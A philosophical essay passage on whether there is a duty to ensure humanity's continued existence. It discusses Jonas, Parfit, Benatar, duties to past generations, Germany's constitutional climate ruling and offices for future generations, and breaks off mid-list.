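The interest theory looks more promising for finding a victim, because it does not require the victim to do anything. On Joseph Raz's version, a person has a claim if some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to a duty. This covers infants and perhaps cats, but it may cover too many people. In Hedahl's example, he has promised Lauren a couch, and she has promised Greg her old one if she gets it. Greg has no couch, so he may have more at stake than Lauren, but Hedahl made no promise to Greg and owes him nothing.

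As Feinberg argued, someone who never exists has no interest in existing, so the pact harms no possible person. But *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) objects to the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. The best case for this objection starts from the idea that existence can be *good for* a person even if it isn't *better for* her than never existing. Someone who enjoys her life has something good, and one might conclude that she had an interest in getting it.

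Even if she did, it would not give her a claim to be created. If other people did what the claim required, she would have no complaint, and if they didn't, she would never exist. So people could respect her right but never violate it. Many other possible people would also have this right. A couple could conceive a different child every month, and any of these children might enjoy life. If each possible child had a claim to exist, every couple would ignore countless claims in the course of ordinary life.

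Two more recent proposals lead to the same result. Hedahl himself holds that a person can decide which of the duties others owe her matter more. In his example, Ted has promised to proofread two papers for Yamilee by the same date but has time for only one. He should ask Yamilee which she would prefer, not toss a coin. If he cannot reach her, he should go by her interests. A government choosing between preserving humanity and fulfilling some other duty could not ask possible people which they would prefer, and they have no interests for it to go by.

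In *Two concepts of directed obligation*, De Kenessey (2024) argues that philosophers have confused two relations. In the *constraint relation*, one person's right gives another a reason not to treat her in a certain way, even when treating her that way would have better results. She can usually waive the right, and anyone who infringes it owes her an explanation and perhaps compensation. In the *accountability relation*, one person can fittingly demand that another act in a certain way, resent him if he doesn't, and decide whether to forgive him.

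Constraint and accountability usually go together, but de Kenessey separates them with an example from Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to stay alive. He infringes the owner's rights and should pay for the damage, but the owner cannot fittingly resent him, because the hiker did what he ought to have done. This is a case of constraint without accountability, and de Kenessey thinks there can also be accountability without constraint, because harm to a person's welfare can justify her resentment even if no right of this kind protects her.

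The pact establishes neither relation with a merely possible person, who has no cabin to break into and no welfare to harm. Nor can anyone repair the wrong in the usual way. In *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, Julian Jonker argues that when someone breaches a duty, the person to whom they owed it is the proper recipient of an apology and the one with the power to forgive. If one of the last people alive came to regret joining the pact in her old age, she could not apologise to the children she never had.

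Jonas would agree with all of this, since he never thought possible people had a claim to exist. He would also say the old woman may be right to regret what she did. He disagrees with the sceptic about the first premise.

### Charity, recycling and the stone pillar

De Kenessey (2019) remarks that it takes work to think of moral obligations that people don't owe to anyone in particular, and gives donating to charity and recycling as examples. Another is the duty not to damage rock formations, which Cruft discusses. A sceptic who holds that every wrong has a victim must either identify someone these duties are owed to or deny that they are duties.

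Recycling is the easiest case, because waste pollutes places where people live, and each household may owe it to those people not to add to the pollution. Charity is harder. A rich woman who never gives anything has refused help to millions of people, but she owed her money to none of them in particular, because she could have fulfilled her duty by helping someone else. The sceptic could say that she wrongs them all as a group. Or he could replace the first premise with another principle Parfit discussed, that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. Her refusal is worse for the people she might have helped, so it can be wrong even if she wrongs none of them individually.

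This weaker principle still permits the pact, but it would also excuse the government that buried toxic waste in cheap drums, because the non-identity problem means that doing so may be worse for none of the people it poisons. The No Complainants Claim can avoid this result, since those people can still say that the government violated their rights. But it has more trouble condemning the miser's lack of charity. A sceptic who wants to condemn both the government and the miser while defending the pact needs a more complicated principle than either.

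Nature is a problem for both. If a hiker destroys a remote stone pillar, the sceptic can point to later hikers who would have enjoyed it. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Routley imagined a case with no later people, in which the last man on Earth spends his final days destroying every living thing he can reach. Many people still think that he acts wrongly. If animals seem to be possible victims, the case can be changed so that he destroys only trees and coastlines.

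The sceptic could reply that people owe such duties to the *moral community*, meaning everyone capable of having duties. But the last man is the only remaining member, and he does not object to what he is doing. The pact raises the same problem, since every living member has agreed to it. The sceptic could also follow Narveson and say that destroying the pillar or the trees shows bad character without breaking a duty. This is a reasonable view of the pillar, but it becomes less convincing as the thing destroyed becomes more valuable, and it may be hard to believe of someone who burns the last forest for fun.

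So a sceptic can keep the first premise only by denying duties that many people accept. But he can reject Jonas's duty without that premise, by admitting that some duties are owed to no one and denying that this is one of them. A duty of beneficence doesn't require anyone to create needy people in order to help them, just as a duty to keep promises doesn't require anyone to make promises. Someone can therefore accept a non-directed duty of beneficence and still see nothing wrong with the pact.

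The duty not to destroy the pillar is closer to what Jonas and Frick need, because it depends on the pillar's value and not on anyone's needs. But it is still a duty to leave something alone. A pillar will stand for thousands of years if nobody touches it, while humanity lasts only if some people have children. So someone could accept that it is wrong to destroy valuable things and still doubt that anyone has a duty to keep them going. Examples of non-directed duties show that a duty can exist even if breaching it wrongs no one, but Jonas and Frick still have to show that there is a duty to ensure that humanity exists.

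### What the living might owe to the dead

Another way to answer the sceptic is to accept that every duty is owed to someone and identify people whom ending humanity would wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile.

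Their main example concerns a liver transplant. Jeff needs part of a liver through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger with no duty to help, donates part of his own liver, which will shorten his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation. Most people will feel that Jeff has wronged Michael as well as harmed himself.

Kaczmarek and Beard state the general rule, which they call the Unfinished Business Account, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, a later reply to a critic. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice beyond what duty requires, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, he wrongs the person who made the sacrifice. People alive today have benefited from many such sacrifices, so they may owe it to the dead not to waste them.

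Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies to Kaczmarek and Beard in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). They write that someone who makes a sacrifice *entrusts* the beneficiary with making the most of it. She objects that trust requires an agreement, which the living never made with their ancestors. If she gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's college, and they renovate their kitchen instead, they have not betrayed her trust.

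Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray her trust, but justifiably, because giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. In their view, someone who benefits from a sacrifice has reasons to use it well, whatever he agreed to and whatever the giver wished. This explains the case of Jeff, who made no promise to Michael. But the last generation resembles the neighbours at least as much as it resembles Jeff. Its members use what their ancestors gave them to live long and comfortable lives, rather than destroying it, and then leave nobody to inherit it.

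Finneron-Burns also finds it unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and looks for the point at which a sacrifice becomes worthwhile. Kaczmarek and Beard say there is no such point, because a sacrifice can always become more worthwhile. On their view, whether the living have a duty depends on how much more worthwhile they can make the sacrifice, how much they would have to give up, and how well doing so fits what they are already disposed to do. This avoids an arbitrary line, but it makes the duty weaker as time passes. A soldier who died in 1944 to free a country has already given several generations a freer life. If humanity ended in 50,000 years, it would be strange to say that the people who ended it had let that soldier down.

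Her other main objection is that the argument assumes that creating happy people benefits them, which the sceptic denies. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but think it is modest. They claim only that the happiness of possible people is one of the good things that past sacrifices made possible, so the dead have a complaint if nobody brings it about. They don't claim that this happiness gives anyone a reason to create those people. They add that people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers whose refusals helped to avert nuclear war. Many of these grateful people would never have been born if the war had happened. Their gratitude seems appropriate even though the officers did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been.

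This is a good answer to a sceptic who is undecided about whether existence can benefit anyone, but it will not persuade Narveson, who denies that it can. He also denies that the living can do anything for the dead, so he thinks thanking them is pointless. Many people disagree, because breaking a promise made to someone on her deathbed seems to wrong her. An interest theorist can explain why, since she had an interest in what happened after her death. Control and demand theorists will find this harder to explain, because the dead can neither waive a duty nor insist on it.

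If the argument works, the pact is wrong even though everyone alive consents to it, because the dead never consented. The genetic policy that leaves later people healthy but unable to question an instruction may also be wrong. Many people have died fighting for freedom, and a population incapable of freedom would waste what they achieved. So Kaczmarek and Beard can support something like Jonas's duty of essence as well as his duty of existence.

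But the duty then depends on historical accident. If earlier generations had been selfish, the living would owe them nothing and could end humanity without wronging anyone. The first human beings had no forebears, so on this account they were free to let humanity die out with them. Most people who think the pact is wrong would still think so if they learned that their ancestors had been selfish.

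Kaczmarek and Beard also set two limits on the duty. The living need not sacrifice more than their benefactors did, and obligations to the past should broadly fit people's long-term interests and their idea of a good life if they are to settle what people ought to do. For the religious converts in Feinberg's version of the pact, having children would go against their beliefs about how to live, so the second limit seems to excuse the people the argument was supposed to condemn.

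Living people may also have a complaint if someone threatens humanity's future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagined people learning that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their own peaceful deaths, or that everyone had become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. He thought many of them would lose interest in what they were doing, and not only in projects like cancer research that may take generations to succeed. If he is right, a government that carelessly sterilised the human race would wrong its own citizens, even if it left their health and comfort untouched. But the people who make the pact have agreed to it, so they have given up any such complaint. A duty to the living therefore forbids some people to end humanity against the will of others, but it doesn't forbid everyone to end it by agreement.

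### Legal duties that give nobody a right

Lawmakers have created duties concerning future generations without giving those generations any rights. LegalReader's *Young Climate Activists Score Win for Future Generations* (2021) reports that Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the state to protect "the natural foundations of life and animals" and links this duty to responsibility towards future generations.

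Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the nature of this duty in its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. People from Germany, Bangladesh and Nepal had complained that the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 did too little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The judges held that Article 20a binds the state and that courts can apply it, but that it gives nobody a "subjective right", a right that a person can assert in her own name. Legislators had discussed an individual right to environmental protection but decided against it when they reformed the constitution in 1994. The judges also held that unborn people and future generations do not yet have fundamental rights. The state's duty to protect the lives and health of future generations is therefore solely "objective", which in German law means that it binds the state without corresponding to anyone's right.

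This is very close to a non-directed duty, and the judges readily said what it requires. The state must aim for climate neutrality, and it must take account of sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. The duty does not automatically override other constitutional interests, but it counts for more as climate change gets worse. So a duty without a right-holder can have definite content and weight.

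The duty in Article 20a of the German constitution is difficult to enforce. When two environmental associations challenged the Climate Change Act as "advocates of nature", the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint because the constitution gives them no standing. The court also found no breach of Article 20a. The complainants living in Germany won part of their case because the Act threatened their own freedoms. It allowed so much pollution before 2030 that the state might later have to drastically restrict people's lives, including those of some people already alive. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out how emissions would fall after 2030.

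The rights of living people decided the outcome, but German law does not rely only on such rights. The Bundesverfassungsgericht also held that the state may restrict fundamental rights only in ways compatible with Article 20a. Someone who challenges a restriction on her own freedom can therefore lead the judges to examine whether the state has kept a duty that it does not owe to her. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of parliament can also ask the court to review a statute without claiming that it violates anyone's rights.

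This is a problem for Narveson's definition, on which any duty that people may enforce must correspond to somebody's right. He could answer that German lawmakers have given future generations rights under another name, but the judges expressly denied that future generations have such rights and could still say what the state had to do. It would be simpler to accept that people can enforce a duty for reasons other than a right, and then ask whether those reasons are good enough. The existence of a law doesn't show that they are, because a legislature can impose a duty for bad reasons.

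Other lawyers take a different view of future people's rights. The preamble to the Maastricht Principles argues that human rights already extend to future generations, since none of the main human rights documents limits them to the present. A draft of the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* uses the more cautious phrase "needs and interests". It defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet", so, like Article 20a, it assumes that there will be some. A state could protect its environment and comply fully with Article 20a even as its population died out.

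UNESCO has come closer to Jonas's view. In 1997 its member states adopted the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which the United Nations later cited as a precedent for its own principles on future generations. Article 3 concerns the perpetuation of humankind itself, not only the conditions that later people will need. The member states could therefore treat humanity's survival as a responsibility of the living without first deciding whether anyone has a right to be born. But the declaration is not legally binding, so unlike Article 20a, it creates no duty that judges can enforce.

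## Who must keep humanity in existence, and by doing what

Someone who accepts a duty to ensure that humanity exists may still not know whether she has to have a child, vote for stricter pollution laws, or do anything at all. This is partly because the duty has two parts. The negative part forbids people to destroy the conditions of human life, and the positive part requires them to ensure that there are people. The duty can be compared to Kant's imperfect duty of beneficence, which requires people to make the happiness of others one of their own ends.

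| | Beneficence | Not destroying the conditions of human life | Seeing to it that people exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it owed to anyone?** | Disputed, but no one in particular can claim help | Not on Jonas's account, though living people can claim much of what it requires | No |
| **How much latitude does it leave?** | Wide | None about the result, some about who bears the cost | Wide, as long as enough people have children |
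| **May others enforce it?** | Not according to Kant | Yes, through laws against dangerous conduct | They may tax people to support parents, but forcing anyone to have a child is far harder to justify |
| **Can anyone discharge it?** | Never for good | Never for good | A generation can do its share, but the next must do the same |

### How far the comparison with beneficence holds

People seem to owe beneficence to no one in particular. Matthew Kramer, whom Cruft cites, holds instead that the people a donor might help share a right "disjunctively", which means roughly that she must help one or another of them. This proposal cannot make Jonas's positive duty one that is owed to someone, because people whom a last generation never conceives cannot share a right as hungry people who already exist can.

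Baron and Fahmy write in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that Kant's duties of virtue are first of all duties to have certain ends, which is why beneficence leaves latitude. A person fails in the duty if she never intends to help anybody, but not if she helps her neighbour and not her cousin. The positive part of Jonas's duty leaves similar latitude, because humanity can continue with a larger or smaller population, and through the children of some couples and not others.

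The negative part is much stricter. A government that has protected the last usable water on Earth for fifty years still may not poison it. But a strict rule about the result does not settle what each person must do when many people cause the damage together. Tiarsmith imagines five people in a sealed biosphere. Four use resources at a rate that would be safe if everyone did the same, but the fifth uses so much that the biosphere will fail. Tiarsmith concludes that none of the five is meeting the obligation, because no one can meet it unless everyone does.

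This is too hard on the four. A group can fail even though some of its members have done everything anyone could fairly ask of them. But Tiarsmith's example also shows that a group can comply in more than one way, since the fifth person could use less or the other four could cut back further. The duty limits the total damage but leaves open how people should divide the burden. Fairness has to settle that, because otherwise, as Tiarsmith recognises, rich countries could stay within the limit by preventing poor ones from developing. He assigns more of the work to powerful states because they have more control over the result.

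One of Kant's reasons against enforcing ethical duties applies to only some versions of Jonas's imperative. Wood (2009) explains that Kant divided duties into juridical ones, which others may enforce, and ethical ones, such as beneficence, which they must not. One reason is that nobody can force another person to adopt an end. A tax office that takes a miser's money cannot make him care about the poor. Similarly, no official could enforce the version of Jonas's imperative that requires people to include humanity's future "among the objects of your will", because this too means adopting an end. But a government can enforce the versions that forbid certain effects, whatever people care about. For example, it can ban a pesticide that causes infertility.

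For Kant, juridical duties correspond to rights, so his scheme has no obvious place for a duty that others may enforce even though no one has a right to have it performed. Germany's constitutional duty concerning future generations is one such duty. Gratitude is the reverse case, because people owe it to a particular person but nobody may enforce it.

Ben's duty to Anna ends when he repays her. Beneficence never ends in this way, because someone who gave generously last year must still care about other people this year. It would require no action, however, if one day nobody needed help. Jonas's duty would always require action, because he held that humanity must continue indefinitely. A generation does its share by leaving a habitable world and successors who can take over the duty, and who must then do the same.

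### A generation that lives for a thousand years

Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) begins with a case that tests both parts of the duty. People discover a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thought this outcome would probably be very much worse than if humanity had continued, because of what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years.

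Unlike the pact to have no children, this choice brings everyone an enormous benefit. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that, on most plausible theories that judge acts by their results, large enough gains to the present generation could make up for the loss of later people. If eight billion people in Parfit's case each live for a thousand years, they have 8,000 billion years of life between them. A steady population of eight billion with ordinary lifespans would have the same total over that millennium, so the treatment adds no years of human life. It gives the same number of years to fewer people, and humanity then ends. To make up for this, the long lives would have to be far better than ordinary ones, unless humanity would soon have died out anyway.

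Jonas would not have settled the matter by adding up the years people live. In his 1972 lecture he pointed out that if people live longer, fewer new people can take their place, and he asked how right it would be "to preempt the place of youth". If lifespans doubled and the population stayed the same, there would be half as many births each year, whereas in Parfit's example there are none. Halving the births might be a loss, but it would not violate the duty of existence.

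Suppose one of the eight billion, Maria, is deciding whether to take the treatment. If many others refuse it and have children, humanity will continue whatever she does. If nobody else refuses, she will have no one to have children with. Her decision makes no difference to humanity's survival in either case, so it is hard to see how taking the treatment would violate a duty to ensure that survival.

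Parfit's own principle does not show that she acts wrongly either. He held that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative "would not be worse for anyone" and has no other moral flaw. He used it to explain the case of Clare, who can conceive a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Clare ought to wait, because waiting would be worse for nobody. But Maria would lose more than nine hundred years of life by refusing the treatment, so the principle does not apply to her, even if the result would be terrible if everyone took the treatment.

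The group, by contrast, could keep humanity going with very little sacrifice from most of its members. If ten thousand people would be enough, only one person in 800,000 would have to give up the treatment. The others could ask for volunteers, support them and their children generously, and still live for a thousand years themselves. If there is a duty to ensure that humanity exists, the group breaks it by failing to make such an arrangement. Individuals can then do wrong too, for example by voting against the arrangement or refusing to pay towards it, although none of them had to be one of the ten thousand.

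The group also breaks the stricter part of the duty, because the treatment destroys the ability to have children. A group that only chose not to have children would have several decades to change its mind. If everyone takes the treatment, nobody can undo the decision, even if they all regret it a year later.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, compares the choice of extinction with a much smaller case, in which a parent could have had a third child but didn't. Few people think that a couple who stop at two children have done anything wrong. Yet eight billion people could do wrong together by making choices that would each be acceptable alone, as is common where effects add up. One walker who picks a handful of wild garlic does no harm, but a thousand walkers may leave none to grow back. The walkers should have agreed on a limit, even though each can fairly say that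 her handful made no difference.

### How a group can have a duty to have children

In his 1979 book, Jonas accepted that the duty to ensure that humanity exists includes a duty to reproduce, though not necessarily for every individual. Loewe (2020), in *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad*, therefore describes this "procreative duty" as a duty of the human species.

A village lifeboat shows how this can work. Suppose the boat needs a crew of eight. The village fails in its duty if the boat stays ashore while a trawler sinks, but no particular villager has to join the crew if enough others volunteer. The rest must help pay for the boat, look after the baker's shop while the baker is at sea, and keep the slipway clear. If the village runs short of volunteers, it has to find out why and make the work easier.

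A woman who never has children can do her full share to keep humanity in existence. She can pay taxes that fund midwives and schools, cover for colleagues who are looking after babies, and support laws that protect the conditions of life. She may also do more for humanity's future as a water engineer or a teacher than she would have as a parent.

Unlike the village, humanity has no council that can make decisions for it. Cruft thinks states, businesses and clubs can have duties but things without a will cannot, and humanity as a whole does not seem to have a will. The duty must then fall on states and other bodies that can act, and where no such body exists, individuals must have a duty to help organise people. For example, if four strangers on a beach could save a drowning swimmer by launching a boat together, the fact that they are not an organised group does not excuse them from doing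 so.

Loewe takes Jonas's "not necessarily" to mean that the duty could sometimes fall on individuals. If only one couple on Earth could still have children, he argues, Jonas's imperative would require them to do so. Group duties usually work this way: if only one bystander can swim, she has to go into the pond to rescue someone. But people don't normally have a duty to rescue others however much they must sacrifice, and pregnancy and years of childcare are a far greater burden than wet clothes. Someone could therefore accept Jonas's collective duty but deny that the last couple must carry it out. Loewe also asks whether anyone could force them to, but that is a separate question, since people may have duties that nobody is allowed to enforce.

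Philosophers have rarely discussed whether there could be a duty to have children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation*, secular debates are mostly about when having a child is wrong. Kant also gives little guidance. Miller (2021) concludes that Kant's works do not offer enough systematic support for the view that it is morally better not to have children.

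An exception is Gheaus (2015), who argues in *Could There Ever Be a Duty to Have Children?* for a collective responsibility to have enough children to spare future people the great harm that depopulation would cause. For example, if nobody had children for forty years, the youngest people would eventually grow old with nobody younger to grow food or work in hospitals. Gheaus thinks this responsibility bears on whether people without children should share the costs of raising children, which fits the example of the lifeboat. Plackovic (2022), in a master's thesis, similarly derives a duty to have children from collective duties to meet people's basic needs. He starts from assumptions that opponents of all procreation accept, including that harms and benefits do not matter in the same way.

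Both arguments avoid the problem of a duty to possible people, because the people who would suffer from depopulation will exist. The duty they support is therefore easier to defend than Jonas's, but narrower. The thousand-year generation might stay healthy, rely on machines for food and care, and never need anyone younger. Neither argument would then give its members a reason to have successors, but Jonas's duty would still apply.

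### Falling birth rates

Falling birth rates have made the positive part of the duty less remote. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that nothing guarantees that the decline after the peak will stop by itself. They want humanity to stabilise its numbers without forcing anyone to have children, but they admit that nobody yet knows how.

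A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman. If the worldwide average were 1.5, each generation would be roughly 70 per cent as large as the one before. A population of ten billion would fall to about ten million after twenty generations, or some six hundred years.

Spears and Geruso object to such a decline long before it threatens humanity's existence, partly because they think a larger population produces more of the ideas that improve everyone's lives. Jonas's duty does not support this objection, because it sets no target for population size, and any of the twenty generations could reverse the decline by having more children. If a pesticide made people infertile, later generations could not reverse the decline that way. People who care about Jonas's duty should therefore worry more about a small risk of permanent infertility than about a century of low birth rates.

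But a duty with this much latitude is easy to postpone. Each of those generations could truthfully say that the next would still have time to act, until no next generation came. Imperfect duties often have this weakness. Someone who must give to charity at some point in her life never has to give today, and may die without giving anything. To avoid this, people would have to agree in advance on a point at which they would act, which Jonas never proposed. It could be a population below which one epidemic or failed harvest could wipe out humanity.

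In an extract from his book *On Natural Capital* (2026), published by Literary Hub, the economist Partha Dasgupta explains why people might leave it to others to keep humanity in existence. He imagines a world in which nobody particularly wants children and everyone considers only what they cost. Each person would rely on others to repopulate the world, and nobody would do it. An artist who expected later people to admire her paintings would then be mistaken. But Dasgupta does not think real people are like this. Parents want to pass on family stories, rituals and values, and their children keep these alive after the parents die.

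If he is right, people usually keep humanity in existence without thinking about any duty to do so. Birth rates can still fall, because people who want a child may be unable to afford one or to find someone to raise one with. In many rich countries, people say in surveys that they would like about two children but have fewer. A government that made housing and childcare cheaper would help them have the families they want, and would do its part to keep humanity in existence without anyone having to have a child out of duty.

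### Who can demand that governments keep the duty?

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy because he thought private conduct was too small in scale. This makes governments the main bearers of the duty, but Jonas doubted that elected governments could carry it out, because they answer to people alive now. "The non-existent has no lobby," he told his audience in 1972, and by the time later people can complain, those responsible will be dead. He asked what force could represent the future in the present, but said philosophers first had to work out what such a force should stand for.

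Jonas's answer in his 1979 book is troubling. Tiarsmith reports that he saw advantages in autocracy, since an autocrat can impose unpopular sacrifices and keep to one policy for decades. Jonas also thought that only an elite could take on this kind of responsibility, and that it might have to deceive people for their own good.

Tiarsmith's best reply is that an autocrat also belongs to the present generation, and has as much to gain as any voter from using up what later people will need. An autocrat who does not care about the future is also harder to remove. Voters do not have to be scientists to recognise the duty. They can rely on experts about the atmosphere, just as people floss because their dentists recommend it, without knowing exactly why it works. Tiarsmith prefers constitutional rules that judges can apply, because judges who never face re-election have less reason to please the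 public.

Living people can also claim more of what the duty requires than Jonas suggested. In *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, Gheaus starts from adults' interest in raising children, which she thinks normally gives them a right to do so. Children alive today will have this right when they grow up, so today's adults owe them the resources they will need to raise children well. Raising children well includes making sure that those children can also become parents, and so on without end. Gheaus concludes that each generation of adults owes the children living alongside it enough resources to sustain human life indefinitely at an adequate level of wellbeing.

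This argument counts against a pesticide that would leave people infertile after five generations. The fifth generation could not have children, so the fourth could not give its children everything it owed them. The same problem then affects each earlier generation, back to the children alive when the government approves the pesticide. They could object on their own behalf, not just for people who do not exist. Loewe reaches a similar result from Kant's principle that people must respect one another's autonomy. A generation that makes the world uninhabitable for its grandchildren takes away its own children's freedom to have a family.

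Between them, Gheaus and Loewe turn much of the negative part of Jonas's duty into duties to living people, but not the positive part, because people with a right to become parents may choose not to use it.

### Offices that speak for future people

Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could request information from ministries and ask for time to give an opinion on a bill. A government trying to pass a budget on schedule had reason to take a request for time seriously. Some members of parliament came to think the office interfered too much in their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post, which future generations could not vote to protect.

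Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a plan for a new stretch of motorway across wetlands near Newport, at a cost of more than a billion pounds. A planning inspector recommended the road, but in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe's opposition may have helped, but the case is weak evidence of what the office can achieve, because conservation groups had also campaigned against the road and the cost alone gave Drakeford a reason to refuse it.

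Both offices were set up to look after people who were expected to exist, so neither was designed to consider whether there would be any. Makoff and Read (2016), in *Beyond Just Justice*, doubt that people should think of later generations as a separate party the living could negotiate with. In their view, later generations are who we will become, and care is a better model for the relationship than a contract or a court case. Care fits the positive part of Jonas's duty better than advocacy does, since an advocate needs a client. But care also needs someone to care for, unless it includes caring that later generations exist at all.

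Charity law offers a better model. Under English law, a person can leave money to maintain a cathedral without giving anyone a personal right to the money. If the trustees spend it on themselves, the Attorney General can take them to court to protect the charity's purpose. A state could similarly appoint an official to challenge policies that threatened humanity's continued existence, and she would not have to pretend to represent anyone. She could act against the pesticide while its effects were still reversible. She could do much less against a unanimous pact to have no children, because the people breaking the duty would include her employers, the judges and everyone else who could enforce it.

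## Miserable futures and the rights of living people

An official whose job was to keep humanity in existence might learn that nearly everyone in later generations will be miserable, and wonder whether she should still protect their existence. Or she might find that she can save humanity only by violating the rights of people alive today. Jonas gave a firm answer to the first problem and a much less certain one to the second.

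### Must humanity continue if life is miserable?

In 1972 Jonas told his audience that the series of generations ought to continue even if unhappiness or immorality persistently predominates. In his 1979 book, translated into Spanish as *Principio de la responsabilidad*, he pointed out that an empty world has no faults, whereas every possible human future has some. He concluded that unless existence has absolute priority over nothingness, people may choose nothingness over any future, however good.

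This follows only for people who count faults and ignore merits. Someone who weighs both can rank a good future above an empty world and a terrible future below it. She need not give existence absolute priority to disagree with someone who would end humanity because it is imperfect.

Jonas's main reason was his claim that the possibility of value is itself a value. He held that this value remains however much evil outweighs good, even if it does so permanently. He also counted the possibility of bad things in favour of existence, because a world with both good and bad at least allows a distinction between them.

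But it is not obvious why the possibility of value should matter so much. Suppose a woman has no bank account, so she has no savings in the bank and owes it nothing. An account would let her save, but also run up debts. If she were certain to spend her whole life in debt to the bank, she would be better off without the account. Similarly, if the possibility of value matters because good things may come of it, then it also matters how much good and how much bad actually come of it. If the possibility matters regardless of what comes of it, Jonas has to explain why. He cannot do so by saying that being able to value things is valuable, because one could then ask why *that* is valuable.

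Jonas thought that nobody can compare nothingness with existence by degrees. This might stop a pessimist from ranking an empty world above a miserable one, but it would also make it hard to rank the empty world lower without an independent reason to think existence good. Jonas looked for that reason in the purposes of living things, but he did not prove that existence is good.

Jonas wrote that pessimism is unproven but hard to refute by pointing to what people feel, and that those who try risk seeming superficial. He therefore did not want to base humanity's right to continue existing on adding up pleasures and pains.

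Jonas's claim is easier to accept about immorality than about unhappiness. People who usually behave badly can still behave well, and he thought this capacity worth preserving. He even hoped that people would never be free of temptation. But being capable of responsibility does not lessen the suffering of people in constant pain.

### Benatar's asymmetry

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks even ordinary lives contain enough suffering to make extinction preferable. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argued that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. This has some appeal, since few people feel sorry that Mars has no happy inhabitants, but many would be glad it is empty if it might have been full of people in agony.

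Benatar inferred that coming into existence harms everyone whose life contains any pain. In his view, the pain is a disadvantage compared with never existing, but the pleasure is no advantage, because someone who never existed would not have missed it. He concluded that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, grants Benatar's asymmetry for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. Benatar assumes that something bad and something neutral always add up to something bad. Mogensen uses lives with two equal periods to show that Benatar has reason to doubt this:

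- Never existing has no score.
- A mildly pleasant life scores 1 in each period and contains no pain.
- A mixed life scores 5 in the first period and −1 in the second.

Benatar says that people should be indifferent between never existing and the mildly pleasant life. The mixed life seems better than the mildly pleasant one, because the additional pleasure is much greater than the pain. If so, the mixed life cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains pain. To avoid this result, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it can ever be better for someone to suffer at one time for greater happiness at another. This would imply, for example, that a walker could never be better off for putting up with sore feet to reach a wonderful view.

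Benatar could reply that pleasure counts when we compare two lives a person might lead, but not when we compare a life with never existing. This would resemble the view that people have reason to keep their promises but not to make promises in order to keep them. He could then say there is a reason against creating the mixed life, even though it is better than the mildly pleasant one. But he could no longer rank the two lives and never existing on a single scale, which makes it harder to say that an empty world would be better "all things considered". Mogensen's argument therefore weakens Benatar's claim about extinction more than it weakens the claim that people have a reason not to have children.

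Jonas could answer Benatar differently, because his duty does not depend on whether existence benefits the people who receive it. He wrote that it is hard to call existence a gift to later people when we impose it on them. In his view, the living give their successors an existence in which they can carry the burden of responsibility. This reply is consistent, but if Benatar were right that existence harms everyone, each generation would harm the next to keep responsibility in the world. Children would then seem to be means to an end, which many people would find harder to accept than the extinction Jonas wanted to prevent.

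### Is human survival desirable?

Someone can reject Benatar's argument and still think some futures would be worse than extinction. A future might contain only four more people, whose whole lives score 6, 6, 2 and −4. Philosophers who agree about these scores may still disagree about whether this future is better than one in which nobody else is born.

Total utilitarians add up the scores and get 10, so they judge the future better than extinction. Others think that a life makes the world better only if it scores above some *critical level*. If that level is 3, they subtract 3 from each score before adding, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 − 7 = −2, so extinction would be better. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so they would also prefer extinction unless these four lives contained no suffering.

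Mogensen also rejects an argument for extinction based on the *asymmetry* that Frick defends, on which a bad life makes the world worse but a good one does not make it better. On this argument, the life that scores −4 counts against this future and the other three do not count in its favour. He points out that this repeats Benatar's mistake, because Broome's greediness objection gives anyone who accepts the asymmetry reason to think that neutral additions can cancel bad ones.

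Unfortunately for Frick, who bases the case for survival on humanity's final value, neutral additions may also cancel good ones. Compare three more possibilities:

- One person exists and scores 5.
- She scores 6, and a second person exists and scores 1.
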